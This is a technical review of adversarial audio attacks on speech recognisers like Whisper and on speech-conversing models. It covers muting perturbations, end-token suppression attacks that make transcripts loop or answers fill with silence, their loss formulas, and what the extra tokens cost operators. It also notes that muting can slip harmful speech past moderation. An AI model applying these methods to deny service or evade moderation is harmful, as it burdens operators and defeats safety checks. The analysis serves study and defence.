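Recordings that escaped muting tended to be long. Whisper-tiny normally transcribed them in about 75 words, and the added sound still reduced that to 11. Nearly all the errors were missing words, with no sign of the insertions that a loop would cause. Raina and colleagues used gradient size to measure how strongly the first token depended on each part of the audio. On muted recordings, it was 835 for the added sound and 5 for the speech. On recordings that escaped muting, it was 101 for the added sound and 192 for the speech.

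In *Universal Acoustic Adversarial Attacks for Flexible Control of Speech-LLMs*, Ma, Qian and colleagues (2025) extended muting to two models that pass encoded speech to a general language model. A 0.64-second sound muted almost no recordings, but a 3.2-second sound muted every LibriSpeech recording on Qwen2-Audio with greedy decoding, and 98.5% on Granite-Speech.

With beam search, only 46% of Granite-Speech's outputs were empty, partly because the settings favoured longer text. Outputs averaged 16.2 words over all recordings, so the non-empty ones must have averaged about 30, compared with 17.8 without the attack. Longer recordings may be harder to mute, which could explain some of the difference. But Ma and colleagues also saw the model repeat phrases when muting failed, so an attack meant to shorten the output can occasionally lengthen it.

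Attackers can also train sounds to mute only some speakers. On Qwen2-Audio, one sound muted 92% of recordings of women and 15% of recordings of men. Another muted 93% of Chinese recordings and no English ones, so testing only in English would miss it.

### Partial suppression

Wong and Shen (2025), in *Whisper Smarter, not Harder*, relaxed the goal so that the end token could appear anywhere in the first few tokens. Their method maximises

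(1/T) · Σ log P_t(end)

where the sum runs over the first T positions of the transcript. This is close to SlothSpeech's average with the sign reversed. The aim was a sound that does enough damage while being quieter and shorter. Based on WER, Wong and Shen suggest that the amplitude limit could fall to about 0.00125 and the length to 0.3 seconds.

The evidence that partial suppression works better is mixed. Wong and Shen compared the relaxed objective with the original on the English-only versions of Whisper-tiny and Whisper-small, using recordings of TED talks. On Whisper-tiny, the relaxed objective muted 98% of recordings, compared with 80% for the original. On Whisper-small, it muted only 23%, compared with 95%, and the average transcript was still more than half its normal length. Wong and Shen say that their training for Whisper-small did not converge, and they ran most of the experiments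 only once.

Another of their results can't be right, because it lists 99.5% of Whisper-small's transcripts as empty but gives an average length of about 123, the normal length without an attack. The muting rates for the two models may have been swapped.

### Users, operators and monitors

An accuracy-only attack is harmful to users because the transcript can look normal. Its length is plausible, and someone who hasn't heard the recording may not notice the wrong words. People who listen to the audio may still understand it easily. In *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, human transcribers had a word error rate of only 5.47% on attacked recordings that caused substantial errors in recognisers. A loop or an empty transcript is much easier to notice. If the loop follows a nearly correct sentence, the user can still read what was said but may have to wait for the repeated text to finish.

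These differences matter to someone who wants to hide speech from a recogniser, whether to protect a private conversation or to get harmful content past a moderation system. PGD or muting already hides speech from the smaller Whisper models, and making them loop adds little except more computation.

The operator pays for the computation that extra tokens require. At 35 decibels on LibriSpeech, PGD multiplied the number of tokens by 1.6 on Whisper-tiny and left it unchanged on Whisper-large. SlothSpeech multiplied it by 5.5 on Whisper-tiny and 3.7 on Whisper-large, and MORE multiplied it by nearly 14 on both.

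Whether an accuracy monitor detects an attack depends on how it calculates WER. Suppose an operator transcribes 1,000 recordings of 20 words each without mistakes, and an attacker then alters ten of the recordings. The WER in the first column divides the total number of errors by the total number of words in the correct transcripts. The other two columns average the scores of individual recordings.

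| Transcripts of the ten recordings | WER, whole transcript | WER, capped | WER, cut and capped | Total words written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All words wrong, normal length | 1% | 1% | 1% | 20,000 |
| Correct, then 250 repeated words | 12.5% | 1% | 0% | 22,500 |
| All words wrong, then 250 repeated words | 13.5% | 1% | 1% | 22,500 |
| Empty | 1% | 1% | 1% | 19,800 |

Uncapped word error rate (WER) rises sharply when a transcript loops, because it counts every repeated word as an error. Capping WER gives all four attacks the same score. If the monitor also truncates the transcripts, it misses the second attack, even though the system's output is 12.5% longer. MORE's doubling loss, used alone, comes close to this case.

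An operator can calculate WER only for recordings that already have a correct transcript, which rules out most live traffic. Token counts are available for every recording. The operator could use them to detect most loops and empty transcripts, but not an accuracy-only attack that leaves the transcript's length normal.

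## The same attack on models that converse in speech

Counting tokens exposes most loops in a transcript, but it doesn't work for language models that respond to speech, because a three-second question may need a one-word answer or a five-minute one. In *Never Stop Speaking*, published in August 2026, Cheng and colleagues attacked three such models with perturbations that made the answers four to five times as long. In the spoken answers they examined, most of the extra output was silence.

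### More room and two end tokens

The model card for Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-Audio-1.5B*, one of the attacked models, lists room for 32,768 tokens, compared with 448 for Whisper. However, the card's sample code stops after 512 new tokens. OpenAI's *Developer notes on the Realtime API* give a maximum of 4,096 tokens per response for gpt-realtime, a commercial voice model. A developer's forum post, *Realtime API instruction limit (16,384 tokens) is too low*, cites a limit of 32,000 tokens for gpt-realtime's successor.

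Cheng and colleagues capped answers at 1,024 tokens because their computing resources were limited. Under that cap, a 200-token answer can grow about fivefold. A cap of 32,000 tokens would allow it to grow 160-fold, but nobody has tested whether a perturbation can make an answer that long.

These models can also finish the words of an answer and keep producing sound. The previous version of LFM2.5-Audio alternates between six text tokens and twelve audio tokens, according to Liquid AI's *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025). When the text is complete, the model writes an end-of-text token, then produces the remaining audio until it writes a separate end-of-audio token. Fun-Audio-Chat, the second model attacked, produces text and speech in parallel and pads the shorter of the two with a silence token, according to the Tongyi Fun Team's *Fun-Audio-Chat Technical Report* (2025). Cheng and colleagues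 don't say which end token they suppressed, but their results suggest it was the one that ends the audio.

It is also unclear what they counted as a token. In LFM2-Audio, each audio frame lasts 0.08 seconds and consists of eight codes. *A Survey of Full-Duplex Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2026) points out that ten seconds of such audio is 125 tokens if one counts frames and 1,000 if one counts codes. They probably counted frames, because a normal answer of 198 codes would last only two seconds. If so, an attacked answer of 942 tokens would last up to 75 seconds.

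### Four losses in one sum

The attack uses projected gradient descent to lower the sum of four losses. The first is a weighted end-token loss:

L(end) = (1/N) · Σ wₜ · zₜ

Here zₜ is the end token's score at step t of an N-step answer. The weight wₜ is 4 · exp(4t/N) if the score is positive and zero otherwise. For positive scores, the weight grows from about 4 at the start to about 218 at the last step, because the model becomes more likely to stop as the answer goes on.

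The second loss is the negative average score of the three most likely tokens at each step, so lowering it raises those scores. This could help when the software picks tokens at random, because even if the end token had a probability of only 0.1% at each step, 55% of answers would end within 800 steps. But Liquid AI's sample code picks each audio token from the four most likely, so the end token can't be picked if it ranks fifth or lower. Raising the scores of other tokens helps push it out of the top four.

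The third loss rewards a longer expected answer. The fourth preserves the meaning of the question. It is 1 minus the cosine similarity between the encoder's outputs for the original and attacked recordings, so it is zero when the two outputs point in the same direction.

Cheng and colleagues altered only the parts of each recording where a detector found speech, to avoid audible noise in the pauses. They limited the perturbation to 0.0001, a twentieth of the limit in MORE's quieter setting. In a 16-bit file, that is about three steps out of 32,768, but they report no listening test.

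### The expected-length formula

The number of tokens in an answer has no useful gradient, so Cheng and colleagues used the expected length instead:

E = Σ t · pₜ · (1 − p₁) · … · (1 − pₜ₋₁)

Here pₜ is the probability of stopping at step t if the answer gets that far. Each term multiplies a length by the probability that the answer ends at exactly that length. The loss is

L(length) = (N_max − E)² / N_max

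where N_max is the token cap. The invented example below has a cap of three.

| | Before the attack | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
| p₁, p₂, p₃ | 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 | 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 |
| Probability of ending at step 1 | 0.10 | 0.0100 |
| Probability of ending at step 2 | 0.18 | 0.0099 |
| Probability of ending at step 3 | 0.36 | 0.0098 |
| Probability of no end token by step 3 | 0.36 | 0.9703 |
| Expected length by the formula | 1.54 | 0.06 |
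| Actual expected length | 2.62 | 2.97 |

Before the attack, the formula gives 1 × 0.10 + 2 × 0.18 + 3 × 0.36 = 1.54. The formula leaves out the answers that never produce an end token, which the software cuts off after three tokens. Including them adds 3 × 0.36, for a total of 2.62.

This omission matters most when the attack succeeds. In the example, nearly every attacked answer reaches the cap, but the expected length given by the formula falls almost to zero and the loss rises from 0.71 to 2.88. An optimiser using the printed formula would eventually make stopping more likely. The length loss still seemed to help in the experiments, so the researchers' code may include the missing term.

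### Scores used as probabilities

The model normally calculates probabilities with a softmax, which compares the scores of all the tokens. Cheng and colleagues looked only at the end token's score. They took a negative score to mean that the model was very unlikely to stop, and they calculated pₜ with a sigmoid, 1 / (1 + exp(−zₜ)). Both shortcuts can be badly wrong, as this example with three tokens shows:

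| End token's score | Other two scores | Weight in the end-token loss | Sigmoid | Softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −4 and −5 | zero | 0.27 | 0.94 |
| 2 | 9 and 7 | positive | 0.88 | 0.0008 |

In the first row, the answer is almost certain to end, but the end-token loss does nothing to prevent this. In the second, the loss suppresses an end token that already has almost no chance of being chosen. A sigmoid suits a separate yes-or-no stop detector, such as the one in SpeechT5, but here the end token's probability also depends on the scores of thousands of other tokens.

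The attack could have used the softmax probabilities, as Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025) did in *VLMInferSlow* to attack models that describe images. They also gave each step ten times the weight of the one before.

The shortcuts evidently did not ruin the attack. A simpler version that lowered only the end token's raw score worked nearly as well, so lowering the score must usually have lowered the probability too. But the paper doesn't report how the scores were distributed, so it is unclear how often the sign was misleading.

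### How much the answers grew

Cheng and colleagues sampled 100 recordings from each of two collections, OpenSLR and QCRI, and ran up to 200 steps per recording. They don't report the collections separately. The table gives the average output and the share of answers that reached the cap.

| Input | LFM2.5-Audio, tokens | At cap | Fun-Audio-Chat, tokens | At cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original recording | 198 | 0% | 214 | 0% |
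| Random noise added | 206 | 0% | 211 | 0% |
| Crabs | 546 | 34% | 594 | 36% |
| ExtendAttack | 496 | 29% | 608 | 48% |
| End-token loss only | 857 | 79% | 870 | 77% |
| All four losses | 942 | 87% | 920 | 84% |

The plain end-token loss accounts for about 90% of the added length. The full attack raised the share of answers that reached the cap by another 7 or 8 percentage points. With samples this small, chance could explain the difference on either model. But the full attack also did better on the third model, Qwen2-Audio, and with greedy decoding on all three, so it is probably a small improvement.

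The attack raised Qwen2-Audio's average output from 187 to 913 tokens, and 83% of the answers reached the cap. The perturbations rarely worked on models other than the one they were made for, and MP3 compression could weaken them.

Crabs and ExtendAttack attack text models through the wording of the prompt. Cheng and colleagues consider them ineffective on audio, but both more than doubled the average output length. An attacker who controls the question can ask for something that takes a long time to answer. A perturbation lets the attacker keep the question short and ordinary, and the attacker can also add it to somebody else's recording.

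Peak memory use rose by 21% on LFM2.5-Audio and 8% on Fun-Audio-Chat. The paper reports no response times or energy use.

### Removing one loss at a time

Cheng and colleagues then removed each part of the attack in turn. They don't name the model, but the share of answers that reached the cap matches Fun-Audio-Chat's. ChatGPT rated from 1 to 5 how well the text of each attacked answer preserved the original answer's content.

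| Part removed | At cap | Tokens | Answer quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 950 | 4.75 |
| End-token loss | 12% | 289 | 4.71 |
| Top-token loss | 80% | 893 | 4.46 |
| Length loss | 79% | 868 | 4.70 |
| Meaning loss | 83% | 938 | 3.92 |
| Restriction to speech | 84% | 945 | 4.52 |

Without the end-token loss, the attack mostly fails. The meaning loss barely affects the length but does the most to preserve the answer. Restricting the perturbation to speech also improves the answer, without reducing the length.

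The full attack's average is probably 920.24 tokens, as in the main results, not the 950.24 listed here. Cheng and colleagues write that removing the meaning loss slightly lengthened the output, which is true only if the average is 920.24.

### Silence instead of repeated words

Cheng and colleagues show the waveform of one attacked answer, in which short pieces of speech alternate with long silences. The words stay mostly the same, but a listener would have to wait through the silences. ChatGPT rated quality from the text alone, so its ratings don't reflect these delays.

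Zolkepli notes that Whisper has no token for silence, so under the same kind of attack it has to either stop or write more text. A model that generates speech can produce silence, and may well do so when it has finished the words but can't end the audio.

Cheng and colleagues attribute the silence to the end-token and length losses together, but they don't describe what the end-token loss produces alone, so this explanation is untested. A long silence could also be a repetition loop in which the model keeps producing the same silent codes. Qwen2-Audio answers only in text, so its extra tokens can't be silence, and the paper doesn't show what they were.

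An operator who keeps only the text of each answer could miss the wasted computation. *Hidden Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on image models that is designed to go unnoticed in this way. The altered images make a model answer normally and then repeat a special token that the software removes before displaying the answer. On Qwen2.5-VL, the average output rose from 80 to 1,543 tokens, of which only about 160 were visible, and the response time rose from 2.7 to 49 seconds. The rated quality of the answers stayed the same. Wenbo Jiang co-wrote both *Hidden Tail* and *Never Stop Speaking*.

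Models that converse in speech may also produce excessively long output without an attack. In the forum thread *Issues with gpt-realtime today?*, a developer posted a log in which a Catalan reply meaning "OK, one second" used 4,096 output tokens, the model's maximum. The log doesn't show what the tokens contained, and the cause is unknown.

Other speech generators fail in ways that are easier to hear. *GEPARD* (2026) describes a text-to-speech model that had trouble stopping after very short texts. An early version returned no audio within ten seconds in 36.7% of 1,600 attempts to say one of eight short phrases, such as "Hello". It also tended to repeat the word.

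### Other models that may be exposed

*Never Stop Speaking* appears to be the only published efficiency attack on models that converse in speech. Most related attacks from 2026 target models that take images or video. One of these, *ChronoPatch*, needs no access to the model's weights.

*VidDoS* (Tang, Dai et al., 2026) attacks models that answer questions about video, often with a single word. It trains one small image patch that also works on new videos. The loss lowers the combined probability of "Yes", "No" and the end token at the first step, then keeps suppressing the end token for the next few steps. The loss uses the model's actual probabilities instead of a sigmoid.

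Their results show how much an amplification factor can depend on the normal length of the answers. On one model, the average output rose from 28.4 to 333.5 tokens, a factor of 12, but the paper lists a factor of 67. The researchers probably averaged the factors for each video. If one answer grows from 2 to 200 tokens and another from 100 to 200, the two factors average 51, although the total token count rises by a factor of only 3.9.

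Nobody appears to have tested an efficiency attack on recognisers such as Qwen3-ASR that use a general language model as their decoder, although Ma and colleagues muted two models with such decoders.

The models may differ in how easily they loop. When Ginjala and colleagues inserted silence into recordings, loops accounted for 57% to 60% of the words Whisper-small wrongly added, 31% to 43% for Granite-Speech and less than 4% for Qwen3-ASR. Long recordings also carry a risk of looping. *Murmur* reports that VibeVoice-ASR looped only on recordings of at least 30 minutes, and that MOSS-Transcribe-Diarize looped in 7 of 96 runs on English meetings, all with recordings of 36 to 50 minutes.

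A model that seldom loops on ordinary speech can still be vulnerable to an attack. Whisper is one such model, yet MORE greatly lengthened its transcripts.

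## What a longer transcript costs in operations, time and money

MORE made Whisper-large write an average of 301 tokens per LibriSpeech recording instead of 22. Gao and colleagues estimate that this takes 13.7 times as many operations (single multiplications and additions), but their estimate leaves out the encoder. With the encoder included, the increase is only about 20%. Response time rises by far more than 20%, because the decoder uses the hardware much less efficiently than the encoder does.

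### Counting the operations

Gao and colleagues use a common rule of thumb of two operations per parameter for each token. Whisper-large has 1,550 million parameters, so each token takes 3.1 billion operations. That gives 68.2 billion for 22 tokens and 933.1 billion for 301, which are exactly the totals they report. Their formula has a separate term for the encoder, but it adds nothing to these totals. They also count all the parameters for every token, including the encoder's, which are used only once per window.

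Whisper-large's weights can be counted from its published dimensions. It has 32 encoder layers and 32 decoder layers, with a width d of 1,280. Most of its weights are in d × d matrices, each with 1.64 million weights. An encoder layer has the equivalent of 12 such matrices, four for self-attention and eight for the feed-forward part. A decoder layer has 16 because it adds cross-attention, as *Application of Whisper in Clinical Practice* (2025) describes. The vocabulary adds 66 million weights and the encoder's first layers add 5 million. The total is about 1,540 million, close to the published figure.

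The following costs arise once per window, because they depend only on the encoder's 1,500 positions:

- The encoder's weights take 12 × d² × 32 layers × 2 operations × 1,500 positions, or 1,887 billion operations.
- Comparing and combining the positions in self-attention takes 4 × 1,500² × d × 32, or 369 billion.
- The first layers take 17 billion.
- Preparing the encoder's output for the decoder's cross-attention takes 2 × d² × 32 × 2 × 1,500, or 315 billion.

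Together they come to about 2,590 billion. The decoder then has these costs for each token:

- Its weights take 2 × (14 × d² × 32 + 66 million), or 1.60 billion operations. The count is 14 matrices instead of 16 because two of them did their work in the preparation step.
- Cross-attention to the 1,500 positions takes 4 × 1,500 × d × 32, or 0.25 billion.
- Self-attention to the t tokens already written takes 4 × t × d × 32, or 0.00016 billion times t.

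This assumes the software keeps intermediate results for earlier tokens in a key-value cache, as Whisper software normally does. The totals below are in billions of operations.

| | 22 tokens | 301 tokens | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate by Gao and colleagues | 68 | 933 | 13.7 |
| Recount, once per window | 2,590 | 2,590 | 1.0 |
| Recount, decoder | 41 | 563 | 13.8 |
| Recount, total | 2,630 | 3,150 | 1.2 |

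One pass through Whisper's encoder takes as much computation as generating about 1,400 tokens with the decoder, three times as many as the decoder has room for. An attack that reached the limit of 444 text tokens would raise the total computation by only 30%.

The same recount for the other sizes, using the average lengths that Gao and colleagues report for LibriSpeech, gives these results:

| Model | Tokens, clean | Tokens, attacked | Factor by Gao and colleagues | Recounted increase |
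|---|---|---|---|---|
| tiny | 22 | 296 | 13.5 | 43% |
| base | 22 | 300 | 13.6 | 33% |
| small | 22 | 214 | 9.7 | 16% |
| medium | 22 | 234 | 10.6 | 16% |
| large | 22 | 301 | 13.7 | 20% |

Whisper-tiny has the largest increase because scoring the vocabulary takes about 60% of its work per token, and that step doesn't shrink much with the model.

The percentages depend on the 30-second window, and any reduction in encoder computation raises them. *Scaling Audio Models Efficiently* (2026) describes a way to run Whisper on shorter input, so that 15 seconds of audio gives 750 encoder positions instead of 1,500. On Whisper-large, that would more than halve the fixed computation, and the same attack would raise the total by 39%.

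For Whisper, the decoder's operations grow almost in proportion to the number of tokens. Gao and colleagues warn that the decoder's computation is quadratically sensitive to output length, since each new token attends to all the earlier ones, but the quadratic term is tiny at these lengths. At the 301st token, self-attention to earlier text takes 0.05 billion of the 1.90 billion operations. It would match the rest of the decoder's work only at around 11,000 tokens.

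### Why time rises faster than operations

A processor has to read a model's weights from memory before it can use them. The encoder reads each weight once and applies it to 1,500 positions. The decoder needs each token before it can start on the next, so it reads all its weights again for every token. *LiteASR* (2025) therefore treats Whisper's encoder as limited by calculation speed and its decoder as limited by memory speed.

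Take an imaginary GPU that does 100 trillion operations a second and reads 1,000 gigabytes a second, running Whisper-large with two bytes per weight:

| | Encoder and preparation | Decoder, one token |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | 2,590 billion | 1.85 billion |
| Time to calculate | 26 ms | 0.02 ms |
| Data to read | 1.5 GB | 1.85 GB |
| Time to read | 1.5 ms | 1.85 ms |

If the GPU reads from memory and calculates at the same time, the slower of the two determines how long each step takes. The encoder then takes 26 milliseconds and each token takes 1.85, so a 22-token transcript takes 67 milliseconds and a 301-token transcript takes 583. The attack raises the number of operations by 20% and the time by a factor of 8.7. During decoding, the GPU's arithmetic units are idle about 99% of the time.

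Gao and colleagues timed Whisper-large and found that inference time rose almost linearly with the number of output tokens. They conclude that output length alone determines how much the model consumes on recordings under 30 seconds. Output length does explain the difference in consumption between two short recordings, but the ratio also depends on a fixed overhead, which makes every amplification factor smaller.

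### Milliseconds per token

The timings in SlothSpeech are enough to separate the fixed time from the time per token. On VCTK, dividing the time the attack added by the tokens it added gives a time per token of

(499 − 308) / (32.03 − 17.66) = 13.3 ms

and the fixed part is 308 − 13.3 × 17.66, or about 73 milliseconds. The same calculation for the other two collections gives similar figures:

| Recordings | Time per token | Fixed time |
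|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech | 13.1 ms | 74 ms |
| OpenSLR | 14.7 ms | 57 ms |
| VCTK | 13.3 ms | 73 ms |

These averages come from short transcripts, so the relation might not hold for long ones. But Haque and colleagues also list the largest values in each set, which for VCTK are 441 tokens and 6,006 milliseconds. For 441 tokens, the line fitted to the averages gives 73 + 13.3 × 441, or about 5,940 milliseconds, which is 1% too low. Because they list the two maxima separately, these could come from different recordings, but the close match makes that unlikely.

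The 13 milliseconds can't be applied to other systems, because Haque and colleagues don't say which size of Whisper or which GPU they used. It is also much longer than the 1.85 milliseconds for the imaginary GPU. Some of the difference may be overhead, since the software has to launch many small computations for each token. The evaluation of *NPUsper*, a system for running Whisper on phones, mentions a similar overhead for dispatching each token's work to the chip.

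On Haque and colleagues' machine, an increase from 22 to 301 tokens would raise Whisper's processing time from 366 milliseconds to about 4.1 seconds. Processing time would increase by a factor of about 11, less than the 13.7-fold increase in tokens.

Faster decoding software would change these figures. *Whisper-Flash* (2026) drafts several tokens in parallel and produces the same transcripts as greedy decoding in less time. Its speedup was 2.28 times for recordings under 5 seconds and 4.02 times for those of 20 to 30 seconds, because the encoder's fixed running time is a larger share of the total for short recordings. Attacked recordings have unusually long transcripts for their length, so their speedup might be even greater, particularly if repeated phrases are easy to draft. But the drafts rely on the audio, which has little to do with the repeated text, and nobody appears to have tested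 the method on attacked recordings.

### The largest possible factor

Under a token cap of N, an attack on a recording that normally produces n tokens can raise the token count by at most a factor of

N / n

With a fixed time F and a time c per token, the limit in seconds is

(F + c · N) / (F + c · n)

The table applies these formulas with the VCTK timings (F = 73 and c = 13.3 milliseconds). It uses transcript lengths of 224 tokens, the default limit in OpenAI's code, and 444 text tokens, the most that fit in Whisper's decoder.

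| Normal transcript | Tokens, cap 224 | Time, cap 224 | Tokens, cap 444 | Time, cap 444 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 tokens | 45× | 22× | 89× | 43× |
| 22 tokens | 10× | 8× | 20× | 16× |
| 100 tokens | 2.2× | 2.2× | 4.4× | 4.3× |

The increase is largest for the shortest utterances, such as a spoken command. The slowest possible response is the same in every row, about 3 seconds under the lower cap and 6 under the higher. This maximum is more useful than the size of the increase for judging whether a system will meet a deadline, since a 43-fold increase and a 4-fold increase can both result in a six-second response. The limits apply to a single decoding pass over one window, and Whisper's safeguards can make the software decode a suspicious window again.

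MORE makes Whisper-large produce 301 tokens, which is already 68% of the 444-token limit. The share is higher if the count left out punctuation. A better attack could therefore add little to the transcript of a 22-token recording.

### Other users on the same server

A busy server groups recordings into batches so that each reading of the decoder's weights serves the whole batch. The effect of a long transcript on other users depends on how the server forms these batches.

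With static batching, the server processes a group of recordings together and can't start the next group until the longest transcript is finished. Suppose 31 recordings in a batch of 32 need 22 tokens each, and an attacked one needs 444. The batch now takes 444 decoding steps instead of 22, so decoding takes about 20 times as long for everyone. Those steps have room for 14,208 tokens across the batch, but the transcripts use only 1,126, so 92% of that capacity is wasted. An attacker can cause nearly the same delay by controlling one recording as by controlling all 32.

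Continuous batching avoids this. The server removes each transcript as soon as it ends and puts a waiting request in its place, so the batch can change at every decoding step. *An Efficient vLLM-Based Inference Pipeline for Unified Audio Understanding and Generation* (2026) describes this as the method used by modern text-serving software such as vLLM. In the example, the attacked recording would occupy one of the 32 places in the batch for 444 steps. In that time, the server would transcribe about 626 ordinary recordings instead of 646, a loss of 3%.

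Wang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service*, measured the effect on a text model, Qwen3-8B, running under vLLM with a batch size of 16. They mixed ordinary requests with requests designed to produce very long answers. When 50% to 75% of the requests were hostile, the other users' time to first token rose by only 3% to 5.7%. The time per token rose by about 5 milliseconds, or 7%, because all the requests share memory bandwidth. Wang and colleagues conclude that such attacks mostly slow the attacker's own requests.

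The result holds only while the server has spare capacity. Their analysis assumes that there is enough memory and that server utilization stays below 1 − 1/B, where B is the batch size, which is just under 94% for a batch size of 16. If three in four requests are adversarial and each takes 20 times as much work as an ordinary one, the average request takes about 15 times as much work as before. The queue on a server sized for ordinary traffic would then keep growing, and continuous batching can't add the missing capacity. Gu and colleagues make the general point that whether a system fails depends on its slack, its limits and what it does with late results, as well as on the amplification factor.

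Memory should be less of a problem for Whisper than for a text model. Whisper-large stores data about the 1,500 encoder positions for every recording, which takes about 246 megabytes at two bytes per number. Each output token adds only 0.16 megabytes. A 22-token transcript needs about 249 megabytes and a 444-token transcript needs about 318, an increase of 28% for 20 times as many tokens. In a text model, a short prompt takes little memory, and nearly all the growth comes from the output.

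A low time to first token is also of little use to someone waiting for a complete transcript, so the 7% increase per token is the more relevant figure for speech recognition. If the attacker altered someone else's recording, continuous batching doesn't help that person, who still has to wait until the loop ends.

It is unclear how many Whisper services have this protection, because there appear to be no published figures on which kind of batching commercial services use. Hugging Face's standard generation function runs a static batch until its longest output ends, whereas vLLM can serve Whisper with continuous batching. Nobody appears to have measured how an attacked recording affects other users of a speech recogniser. Models that generate speech are harder to run on software like vLLM. *An Efficient vLLM-Based Inference Pipeline for Unified Audio Understanding and Generation* explains that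 standard engines assume a single stream of text tokens, which creates difficulties for models that predict several tokens at once.

Batching also reduces the extra server time an attack causes. At each step, the imaginary GPU reads the 1.6 gigabytes of decoder weights once for a batch of 32 recordings, but it still has to read 0.25 gigabytes of encoder data for each recording. The time per token falls from 1.85 to 0.30 milliseconds, while the encoder still takes 26 milliseconds per recording. Going from 22 to 301 tokens then multiplies the server's time per recording by 3.5, compared with 8.7 without batching.

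Real servers seem to fall on both sides of that estimate. At a batch size of 96, the encoder took about half of *Whisper-Flash*'s time, and *Whisper-Flash* was 1.65 times as fast as greedy decoding. If the encoder took equally long under both, it took about 30% of greedy decoding's time. Producing 13.7 times as many tokens would multiply the other 70% by 13.7 and the total by about 10. For the turbo version of Whisper, *LiteASR* found that the encoder can take more than 90% of the time at a batch size of 8. The same increase in tokens would then multiply the total by at most 2.3. Turbo may loop more often than large-v3, but each loop adds much less time.

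### Energy

Haque and colleagues mention draining batteries as one aim of their attack, but nobody appears to have measured the energy an attacked speech recogniser uses. Neither the number of operations nor the running time is a safe substitute, because MORE would increase energy use on Whisper-large by about 20% if energy followed operations, but several-fold if it followed time.

Energy use probably tracks time more closely than operations, because moving data takes energy and a GPU draws power even when its arithmetic units are idle. Suppose the imaginary GPU draws 300 watts while encoding and 200 while decoding. The encoder would use 7.8 joules for either transcript, while the decoder would use 8.1 joules for 22 tokens and 111 for 301 tokens. Total energy would rise by a factor of 7.5, a little less than the factor of 8.7 for time. The power figures are invented, but the energy factor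 would stay between 5 and 9 if decoding drew anywhere from 100 to 300 watts.

*NPUsper* provides a baseline for phones. It ran Whisper on a Samsung S25 at an average of 0.46 watts and 0.92 joules per inference, not counting the power the phone uses anyway. The systems it was compared with drew 6.3 to 8.8 times as much power. A phone battery holds roughly 54,000 joules, so an inference that used 20 times the baseline energy, or about 18 joules, would take 0.03% of the charge. An attacker would need around 3,000 such inferences to empty the battery. A single altered clip can delay a phone noticeably but can't drain its battery, though an app that listens all day might be more exposed.

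Energy per token can be a misleading measure of efficiency. In *NPUsper*, two of the competing systems scored well on it because they regenerate many of the same tokens in each inference, so their energy use is divided by a larger number. A looping transcript would look efficient for the same reason.

### Who pays for the extra tokens

Someone who runs Whisper on their own hardware pays for the processor time. Transcription services charge by audio length or by token, and OpenAI's *Audio* documentation describes both methods. If a transcript loops, a customer charged by token pays for the repeated text, while a service that charges by audio length bears the extra cost itself.

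OpenAI's *GPT Transcribe* page lists a price of $0.0045 per minute of audio for its current model for recorded files, and its *GPT-Live-Transcribe* page lists $0.017 per minute for the live version. OpenAI's hosted version of Whisper costs $0.006 per minute. The cheapest service compared here is a hosted turbo model, which Cloudflare's *whisper-large-v3-turbo* page lists at $0.000513 per minute. Other models are priced by the token instead. OpenAI's *GPT-4o Transcribe* page lists token prices for an older model, Vercel's *Gemini 3.5 Transcribe* page lists them for a Google model that Vercel resells, and Google lists them for general models that accept audio, such as Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite.

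| Service | Unit | Price | Charge for 1,000 extra output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Transcribe | minute of audio | $0.0045 | none |
| GPT-Live-Transcribe | minute of audio | $0.017 | none |
| Whisper at OpenAI | minute of audio | $0.006 | none |
| Whisper turbo at Cloudflare | minute of audio | $0.000513 | none |
| GPT-4o Transcribe | million tokens | $2.50 in, $10 out | $0.010 |
| Gemini 3.5 Transcribe at Vercel | million tokens | $2 in, $12 out | $0.012 |
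| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | million tokens | $0.30 in, $2.50 out | $0.0025 |

These prices show who would pay if an attack worked, and they are no evidence that one would work on any of these models.

When a provider charges per minute of audio, a ten-second clip costs the customer the same whether its transcript has 22 tokens or 444, and the provider pays for the extra computation. Whether the provider loses money depends on its margin. In the *Whisper-Flash* tests, the common program faster-whisper transcribed 139 seconds of audio per second at a batch size of 32. At that speed, on a GPU that rents for an assumed $2 an hour, an hour of audio would cost the provider 1.4 cents. If an attack multiplied the GPU time by 10, it would cost 14 cents. A provider charging OpenAI's Whisper price would take in 36 cents for that hour and still cover the GPU. At Cloudflare's price, it would take in about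 3 cents, too little to cover the GPU, although a turbo model's costs should rise by a smaller factor.

When a service charges per token, its customer pays for the longer transcript. GPT-4o Transcribe can write at most 2,000 tokens, so a clip that normally produces 22 tokens and costs $0.00022 in output could cost up to $0.02, about 90 times as much. If a company transcribes 100,000 such clips a day from its callers and attackers push 1% of them to the limit, the daily charge for output rises from $22 to about $42.

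The attacker in that example pays nothing, because the company sends the recordings to the service. An attacker using their own account would pay for every extra token, so token pricing discourages direct attacks on the provider. Pricing by the minute protects a company that accepts recordings from strangers, but it lets an attacker with an account use extra processor time without paying more.

OpenAI is moving towards charging by the minute. According to its list of retired models, it will shut down GPT-4o Transcribe and its smaller version on 26 February 2027, and it recommends the two models with per-minute prices as replacements. Its hosted Whisper closes on the same day. After that, OpenAI itself will bear the cost of overlong transcripts in its dedicated transcription services. Customers will also get less information about them, because usage records for per-minute models give only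 the seconds of audio, while those for token-priced models include the number of output tokens. Customers can still find a loop by checking the length of the text.

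## What an attacker needs, and how well the perturbations survive outside the laboratory

SlothSpeech, MORE and the attack in *Never Stop Speaking* all assume that the attacker has the model's weights and the complete recording, and can deliver the altered audio to the model intact. Someone who uploads a file to a service running an unmodified Whisper may meet all these conditions. They are harder to meet if the attacker has to guess which model is in use, or if the sound first passes through a phone line or a room.

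### Access to the weights

All three attacks, as published, compute gradients through the model, so an attacker needs its weights to run them. Anyone can download Whisper's weights, so an attacker can make the perturbation on a private copy without querying the target service. The attacker still has to guess which size of Whisper the service runs, whether the operator has trained it further, and how the software picks tokens.

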